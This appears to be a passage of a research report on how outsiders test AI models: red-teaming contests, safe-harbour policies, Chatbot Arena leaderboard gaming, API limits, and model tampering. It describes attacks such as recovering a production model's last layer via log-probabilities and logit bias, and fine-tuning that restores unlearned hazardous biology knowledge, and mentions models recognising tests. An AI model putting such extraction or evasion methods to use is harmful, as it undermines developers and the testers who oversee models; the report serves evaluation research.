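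A crowd is much worse at measuring how often a problem occurs. If a model makes a certain mistake once in a hundred conversations, someone who has eight conversations will miss it about 92% of the time. More people help only if they repeat the same test, but contestants have good reason to try something new. The conversations at DEF CON 31, if spread evenly over eight models and 21 challenges, would come to about 104 for each pairing of model and challenge, nearly all worded differently. To measure a rate, a tester needs to choose the questions in advance, send them many times and count every answer. This is tedious by hand, but a tester with API access can easily script it, although some APIs withhold useful signals.

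Finding the cause of a failure is even harder, because testers cannot distinguish the model from its filters through a chat window. At DEF CON 32, the judges needed to know how the filter was connected, so even a complete record of prompts and answers may not be enough to identify the cause.

A contestant usually cannot confirm a fix, because the developer makes it after the contest has ended. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but nobody could check that at the event. Gray Swan's organisers turned successful attacks into a benchmark, which they ran on 19 models and can run again on new ones. They can then see whether a known weakness has gone, although a model that resists the old attacks may still fall to new ones. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that testing becomes a performance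 unless someone tracks the problems it finds and verifies the repairs.

### Testers without an invitation

People at DEF CON 31 won points for making chatbots produce misinformation, which could have broken the companies' terms of service if they had done it at home. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, including attempts to get around safeguards. A company could close the account of anyone who broke these terms, or take them to court.

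The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot judge how careful the research was. They do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who reported that Midjourney's text-to-image system had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney later added penalties for such research to its terms.

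Longpre and colleagues describe a wider effect on research, with some researchers choosing less sensitive subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts. Much of the work concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers without an account to lose, and on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. As they acknowledge, it leaves out anyone who was deterred from doing the research at all, so it may understate the problem.

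Companies have a serious reason for these restrictions, since research and abuse look alike from outside. A request for malicious code reads the same whether it comes from a professor or a criminal. If a company exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty in protecting researchers' accounts is telling research from abuse without greatly burdening developers.

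### The 2024 safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith. In the United States, this would mean waiving claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts and would restore any it wrongly suspended.

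In return, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone and report flaws promptly. They would also have to keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The legal promise largely avoids the problem of telling researchers from criminals, because a court can examine afterwards what someone did with the results, and an abuser would not meet the conditions for protection. But this depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic offered protection for security research but kept that decision to themselves. A company's promise also cannot prevent a criminal prosecution, which a researcher could face for testing whether an image model will produce illegal pictures.

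Protecting accounts is harder, because the company has to act while the requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers and give them access through keys that the developer can trace to the institution, and the institution would answer for any misuse. The company would no longer choose the researchers, but it could still choose only friendly institutions, and an artist like Southen might not belong to one. The other way is an appeals process open to anyone, ideally with independent reviewers, but the research would have to stop during the appeal.

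### What changed by 2026

OpenAI had already widened its safe harbour to include "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the proposal. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, a post by the same researchers, names Cohere as another partial exception. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its API if they disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

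Researchers also asked for an exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law so that people could study bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress rejected the request in October 2024 on the advice of the US Copyright Office, which concluded that most of the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms rather than from Section 1201. An exemption would have removed one legal threat, but a company could still have closed a researcher's account.

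In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues shift their emphasis from permission to reporting. They call for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports about more than security and offer testers legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The Gray Swan results support a shared system, since reporting an attack privately to one company does little good when the attack also works on other companies' models.

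In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps others receive reports from outside hackers, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research, extending its 2022 wording for traditional security research. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue or report the researcher. The protection covers tests for unintended outcomes as well as security flaws, which makes it much broader than most 2024 policies. It may not cover people who copy a system to build a competitor or who withhold their findings until someone pays them.

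The statement is a template, so it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it, and it covers only systems those companies own or control. If a shop adopts it for a chatbot built on another developer's model, the shop can authorise tests of its chatbot, but the model's developer can still enforce its own terms. The statement includes no promise to restore suspended accounts and no appeals process, so a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit could still be locked out before finishing the test.

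## Unequal access to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard

Voting on a public leaderboard is simpler than trying to make a model fail in a red-teaming contest, because people only have to choose which of two answers they prefer. The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers launched in May 2023 and which later became LMArena and then Arena. Developers advertise their scores there, and those scores now influence billions of dollars of investment, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025). By early 2025, some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model on the site and publishing only the best result.

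### From votes to a rating

A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two models, labelled Model A and Model B. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after voting. This prevents voters from favouring a model for its reputation. The platform picks the pair, so a voter has even less control than someone who queries a model through an API. The votes are still informative. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that they agreed well with expert raters' choices.

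A simple win rate would flatter any model that met weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength β_i and assumes that it beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_j − β_i))

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converts them into points on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The odds in each pair are 64 to 36, so the difference in strength is ln(64/36), about 0.58, which is 100 points. A is then 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of battles against C, although the two have not been paired in any battle.

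The gaps at the top are much smaller. In mid-November 2026, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1526 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 24th with 1485. Voters would prefer Carbon in only about 56% of battles between them. An extra 20 points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to third, so a small error in a score can matter a great deal to a developer.

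### Private tests and the best of many scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that developers could enter unreleased model variants under code names, receive the scores privately and publish only the score they liked. LMArena left these private battles out of the data it released, so the researchers used a script to look for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, the script collected 5,864 battles and asked the competing models who they were. By matching the answers to companies, the researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs.

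The counts are approximate because a model can misidentify its maker. The period also included Meta's preparations for a major release, Llama 4. Several of the researchers also worked at Cohere, a competing developer that had complained to LMArena about how rarely its model appeared. Still, the private variants existed, and LMArena did not dispute that developers could test them.

In the auditing games, the testers' results depended on how much access they had. On Chatbot Arena, the developers had privileged access because they knew how many variants they had tried and what each had scored, while voters and readers saw only the published result. Recalculating the ratings from the released votes would not have revealed the discarded variants.

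Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1300. Because each copy receives a limited number of votes, its measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single score is right on average, but the highest of several scores is too high on average because the developer has selected the one with the most favorable error.

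If F(x) is the probability that one copy scores x or less, the probability that all N copies do so is F(x)^N, which shrinks as N grows. For a score of 1320, F is about 0.9772. With 27 copies, the chance that at least one scores above 1320 is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

| Identical copies tested | Expected best score | Chance that the best score is more than 20 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1300 | 2% |
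| 2 | 1306 | 4% |
| 5 | 1312 | 11% |
| 10 | 1315 | 21% |
| 27 | 1320 | 46% |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlapped and the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can pick the best score benefits from noise.

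The two sides disagree much more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues gave two different figures from simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants and, elsewhere, about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily.

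That spread explains most of the disagreement. A gain of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, whereas a gain of 50 points from 20 tests implies about 27. If only luck separated the variants, LMArena's smaller figure would be more believable, since a few thousand votes leave an error of about 5 points. But voters also prefer some variants to others. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be chance, but new votes would not remove the part that comes from real differences.

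LMArena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit only if the version that wins votes on the site is also better for people who use it elsewhere.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score put that version ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers then discovered that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. Meta had labelled the leaderboard version experimental and said it was optimised for conversation. heise online noted that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

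LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes how this version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters.

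The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Chance errors of the size shown in the table would hardly explain such a fall. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025).

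This was a much larger problem than keeping a lucky score, because even an accurate rating of the experimental model could mislead anyone deciding whether to use Maverick. Meta had released Maverick's weights, so outsiders could run the model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. They could not examine variants that Meta had tested and withdrawn.

### Who receives the prompts

Developers also get data from the leaderboard. When a company runs its own model for Arena through an API, it receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of this data from the number of battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which people can download, shared 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

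LMArena objected that the researchers' figure of 8.8% for open models' share of battles left out models such as Llama and Google's Gemma, and put the share at 40.9%. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the dispute is mostly about which models to call open.

The shares were unequal partly because the platform chose some models for battles more often than others. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in about 34% of sampled battles, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, exceeded 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. Developers also got more data by testing more private variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three. A developer whose model ran on another company's servers could often get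 only public data or request 20% of its own model's battles.

To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, changing only the proportion of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

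| Arena examples in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers concluded that Arena data had made the model better at the kind of prompts found on Arena, but not better in general. Some prompts are also repeated, and 7.3% of those that visitors sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

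LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an AI judge, so the 112% is not a gain on the leaderboard itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those from human votes. But a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained on prompts from the same site. MMLU is also a poor measure of whether people outside Arena would prefer the new answers. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps a model with similar prompts, but it doesn't show how far that model would climb the leaderboard.

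Singh and colleagues also objected that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models in battles, while listing only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, but the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model especially good at Russian would have gained from this change only if it was still in battles. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of all four.

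### New rules, with private results still allowed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the platform had room for, that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had left this unclear. Even when every developer has the same permission, it most helps companies that can afford to produce dozens of variants.

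LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) made the permission explicit that September. It also introduced a "preliminary" mark for models that had been tested anonymously, which stays until enough people have voted on the released model. This is a sensible remedy for lucky scores. In the example of the 27 copies, the winner's expected score in private testing is 1320, but new votes alone would average 1300. The mark does not help when a developer has tuned its model to Arena's voters.

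The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) address the Llama 4 case more directly. A developer that wants a public score just before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Developers also cannot stop a test of a model that is already public.

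The platform has grown considerably. Mehr News Agency's *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026) reported more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models in the main text leaderboard by August 2026. Arena has also improved how it handles votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a filter for voters with abnormal patterns and, in May 2026, a correction for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in a newly introduced kind of battle.

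Arena is now also a business that sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with. Selling evaluations gives Arena a financial reason to keep large developers happy, but is not evidence that it has altered any score. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation.

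Private testing continues under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which were still in force in late October 2026. Developers can enter several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variant. They also receive conversation data from these tests. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it accepted their request for a public list of retired models and now usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing. The November 2026 ranking showed that Gemini 4 Carbon had received 4,273 votes, but not how many other versions, if any, Google had tried first.

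## What a commercial API withholds from testers

An API account gives a tester much more control than a Chatbot Arena voter has. For a few dollars, a tester can choose a model, send it the same question hundreds of times and store every reply. But AI companies sell these accounts mainly to software developers, who need good answers. The companies often withhold the probabilities behind an answer and the reasoning that led to it, and a tester can't easily check whether a model has changed since last month.

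### Counting rare failures

Even a very rare failure can matter. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 replies to a common question, and a million people ask that question, about ten will get dangerous advice. A tester who sees only text can look for this failure only by sending the question repeatedly and reading the replies.

If the model fails with probability p, the chance that n replies contain no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

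(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a tester asks a model the same question 100 times and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 replies without a failure, and the result applies only to that question. Sampling is impractical for much rarer failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true rate is far below 1/n, n samples will almost always contain no failures, so the count cannot distinguish a rate of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

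Log-probabilities let a tester calculate the chance of a particular reply without seeing the model give it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probability of the reply is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. For example, if a harmful reply has five tokens with log-probabilities of −0.9, −3.2, −2.1, −4.0 and −1.3, the total is −11.5, and the probability of the reply is e^−11.5, or about 1 in 100,000.

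But the number covers only that exact wording, and the model could give the same advice in other words. If there were a thousand versions, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, the model would give the harmful advice in 1% of its replies. The probability of one wording is therefore only a minimum for the failure rate. Someone who reads samples will recognise the advice however the model phrases it, so it makes sense to use both methods. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer also depends on that reasoning, which differs from one attempt to the next.

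*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) avoids part of the wording problem by tracking telltale keywords instead of complete replies. Its method takes the highest probabilities in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries and extrapolates to the much larger number of queries that a model receives in use. For behaviours that had not appeared in the test, its frequency forecasts had an average error of 0.76 to 0.84 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.31 to 4.04 for a method based on a standard bell-shaped curve. A tester who saw only text would have counted zero failures and had nothing to extrapolate from. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's activations for the region where failures occur, which requires white-box access.

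### How log-probabilities gave away part of a model

In 2024 researchers showed how an outsider can work out part of a commercial model's design from its log-probabilities. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the internal list is much shorter, perhaps a few thousand numbers. The list's length, called the model's width, gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and many companies keep it secret.

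Because the list is so short, the scores for any prompt are a mixture of the same few thousand patterns. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out the number of patterns, which is the width.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on open models whose widths were public. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of the six models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

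With OpenAI's permission, they then tried five of its commercial models. The models did not return full sets of scores, so the researchers reconstructed them using the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and the logit bias setting, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. For two older models, ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the whole last layer of weights, for less than $20 in total. They deleted the data afterwards.

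Carlini and colleagues had recovered only one layer, saw no obvious way to reach the others and expected "no immediate practical consequences". Still, nobody had extracted such precise information from a commercial language model before, and the attack relied on two settings that looked harmless, logit bias and log-probabilities. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive. The researchers had suggested several remedies, such as blocking requests that use both settings together, limiting the number of requests or adding noise to the output. All of them make an API less useful to honest customers.

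An earlier restriction was probably worse for testers. Until 2023, OpenAI's customers could submit their own text and get back the log-probability of every token in it, which the five-token calculation requires. After OpenAI removed this option, customers saw log-probabilities only for the tokens the model generated and a few likely alternatives to each. Where an API allows prefilling, a tester may be able to build the harmful reply one token at a time, but only until the next token is too unlikely to appear on the list.

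Reasoning models can be even more restricted. In July 2025 Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed log-probabilities, logit bias and temperature (which controls how random the replies are) among the settings that the reasoning models did not support. Without log-probabilities, testers have to go back to counting replies to estimate how likely each one is.

Some researchers think the restrictions are a mistake. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) reported the same weakness independently of Carlini and colleagues, but saw no need for providers to change their APIs because it judged that the benefit to customers outweighs the harm to providers. The structure that an outsider can recover works as a signature of the model, so customers can use it to check whether a provider has replaced or updated the model they pay for. But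 the leak may be wider than either group showed in 2024. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores of just the 20 most likely tokens predicted, better than chance, many attributes that the question had not asked about.

### Hidden reasoning and its summaries

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Users saw a model-written summary instead of the chain of thought itself. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it hoped to monitor the raw reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. This works only if the model can reason freely, so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users reasoning that lacked this training. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.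 OpenAI's later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason.

The safety argument explains why the general public should not read the model's raw reasoning, but it is much less convincing for researchers whose job is to study what models do wrong. The argument about competitive advantage applies to both groups, because a rival could pose as a researcher and train its own model on the reasoning.

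Anthropic made the same change later. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned summaries. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* still told customers who needed the full text to contact the sales team. By late November 2026, Anthropic's *Thinking* said that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought and that it is summarised to prevent misuse.

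OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking* described similar rules in June 2026. A newer Japanese edition of Google's guide, *Gemini の思考*, covers Gemini 3.8 Flash and warns that a summary may be empty or missing. The main exception is gpt-oss, a family of downloadable OpenAI models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host these models how to return the raw reasoning, but notes that OpenAI's own hosted models will not do so for now.

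| Model | Raw reasoning | What a customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | A summary on request; for the latest models, OpenAI may first verify the customer's organisation |
| Google's Gemini | No | A summary on request |
| Anthropic's Claude | No | A summary; on newer models, only on request |
| gpt-oss, downloaded | Yes | The complete text |

Customers of all three companies pay for reasoning they cannot read. In a sample bill in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. The companies' APIs can also send customers the reasoning in encrypted form, so that software can return it and the model can continue from it. A tester may therefore have the whole chain of thought on disk but be unable to read it.

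A summary of a model's chain of thought is a poor substitute for the full text when a tester is looking for something unusual, such as signs that the model recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Suppose the model writes "this looks like a test" in 10% of its chains of thought, and the summaries omit the remark half the time. The tester then counts 5%, and can't correct the figure without knowing the omission rate. Anthropic says that its summaries, which a separate model writes, preserve the key ideas, but a passing remark about being tested is not a key idea in the solution to a maths problem. Testers can usefully investigate any such remarks they find in summaries, but they can't conclude much from finding none.

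Testers could ask the model to write out its reasoning as part of the answer, but such explanations are unreliable, and Anthropic warns that several of its newest models may refuse to give them. Companies have shown raw reasoning to a few selected evaluators, but ordinary accounts do not show it. Researchers without that access can study the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, although the findings may not hold for the larger models that most people use.

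### One name, several models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that GPT-4 told prime numbers from composite ones with 84% accuracy in March 2023. In June, the service with the same name scored 51%, about the same as chance, while the older GPT-3.5 had become much better at the task. GPT-4 declined partly because it followed instructions to work step by step less readily. It may have been just as able to recognise primes as before, so the score is evidence of changed behaviour more than of lost ability. Even so, by June a published March result would have described a model that customers could no longer expect to get.

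*ChatLog* (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some every month and others every day, because testing a model on only two dates cannot show when it changed or whether it changed gradually.

Many providers now offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) argues that users have no practical way to verify this. A provider might switch to different hardware or software, or adjust the model after someone publishes a new jailbreak. The paper's method compares log-probabilities over time, using simple statistics to allow for the small random differences that appear even when requests are identical. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at a fraction of the cost of two leading alternatives. Testers lose one of the cheapest ways to notice that a model has changed when an API withholds log-probabilities.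 *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to detect changes as cheaply as possible with only an ordinary customer's access.

A model's name does not always identify the version being tested. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model page from September 2026, lists a default version with the same name as the model and no date. If a tester reports results for "gpt-6-astra", readers cannot tell whether a later test under that name used the same version.

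The interface can change as well. In a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a user reported that one of the summary settings had stopped working. Someone who replied reproduced the fault on three GPT-5 models and reported it to OpenAI. A tester counting suspicious remarks in these summaries would have seen the number drop to zero, even if the model's reasoning had not changed.

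Companies eventually withdraw old versions of their models. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it reported that the model responded safely to 93.4% of especially difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-4o. It has since retired o1-preview from the API. Outsiders can no longer repeat the test through the API or try a better one on the same model, so they have to rely on OpenAI's figure. If a model's weights are public, outsiders can keep testing it as long as somebody keeps a copy.

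### Checking what an endpoint serves

Public weights create a different problem, because many companies can host the same model. Large models need expensive hardware, so testers often use a provider's endpoint, a server address to which they send queries. The provider may have quantized the model (stored its weights at lower precision) to save money, fine-tuned it, or set it up incorrectly. A safety test then measures the provider's version, even if testers report the results under the original model's name.

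Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that needs only text. The tester sends a set of prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting several replies to each. For any two replies to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. If both sources run the same model, a reply from each should match about as often as two replies from one source. The test combines the average counts into a distance:

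D = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If two replies match at 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same source or different sources, the distance D is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If replies from different sources match at only 9 positions on average, D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether that could be chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often D is at least 6.

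In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test's median detection rate for typical alterations was 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at detecting a slight rounding of the weights alone. Swapping in a different model was easier to detect. When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models with each other, the test detected every swap except some of those between Llama models, where it succeeded about three times in four.

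In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. At a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would account for only one or two. Some endpoints' replies differed more from the original model's than a different model's would have. The test does not show why the replies differed or whether the altered versions are worse, but it is strong evidence that the name a model is sold under does not guarantee its behaviour.

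Testers of a closed model have no published weights to compare against, so their reference has to be the developer's own API or replies saved earlier. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the developers' APIs to check "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers to maths and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as honest, because the test covers only the samples the tester collected.

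A dishonest provider also has ways to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several, including recognising benchmark questions and using the real model only for those. Another is to send some of the requests to a cheaper model. If the real model gets 90% of questions right, the cheaper one gets 60%, and the provider diverts a tenth of the traffic, the tester measures about 87%. On a test of 200 questions, a three-point drop could easily be chance.

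Two papers from October 2026 address this kind of partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers also use different settings, such as temperature or a hidden system prompt. These settings shift all the replies a little, whereas partial substitution produces individual replies that would be strange coming from the claimed model. By looking for these outliers, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers. The researchers created the mixed traffic themselves, so it is less clear how well the method would work against a provider trying to evade it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method that also tries to identify the substitute and estimate its share of the replies, and tests it on 16 models from 10 families.

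### What researcher access programmes add

Several developers have programmes for outside researchers, but these mostly make the standard product cheaper. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes an offer of up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months, for the company's publicly available models. Applicants must belong to a university, nonprofit or other research organisation, and OpenAI is especially interested in those with limited funds. In July 2026 OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which is mainly for scientists who want to use AI rather than test it. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme centred on model access, training and hands-on support for scientific work.

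Anthropic gives free API credits to people who study AI safety and alignment. Its help page, *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), says the programme is for topics the company considers high priority. This is reasonable for a company spending its own money, but it means the developer influences which questions outsiders can afford to investigate about its models.

The credits help researchers who would otherwise have to stop after a few hundred queries, but they help less with detecting rare failures. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, a reply as long as the one in OpenAI's sample bill would cost about 1.2 cents, most of it for hidden reasoning. A $1,000 grant would then buy around 84,000 replies. If none of them showed a failure, the researcher could rule out a failure rate above roughly 1 in 28,000 for a single prompt, but testing that prompt would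 use up the whole grant.

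## Studying a model's internals without receiving its weights

APIs usually don't let testers read a model's activations or change its weights. The simplest solution is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Open-weight models are in effect public white-box testbeds, so when a tester publishes a method, others can repeat it on the same model.

Researchers have designed ways to run the same experiments on closed models using the developer's computers, so that the weights never leave. Parts of these designs already work with open models, but there is much less evidence that they would satisfy a company that needs to protect its secrets.

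### Testing a model by altering it

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether altering a model reveals dangerous knowledge that prompting misses. They used eight training methods, known as unlearning methods, to try to make Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct forget biology that could help someone cause harm. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one that another group had released, for a total of 65.

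They then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five used only prompts, with added text designed to work on any question. The other six tampered with the model itself: two changed its activations, one deleted its less important weights (pruning), and three fine-tuned it on either ordinary Wikipedia text or biology papers. The score was the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would get about 25%.

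| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Most of the knowledge was still there after representation rerouting, but a tester with only prompts would have concluded that the method had worked almost perfectly. The prompt attacks were stronger than an API customer could normally manage, because two of the five used the model's gradients to find effective wording. TAR resisted tampering best, but the TAR models often struggled to write fluently, which makes their resistance less impressive.

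The fine-tuning probably did not just reteach the models the biology. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model is unlikely to have learned so much biology in one step.

### What tampering predicts about prompts

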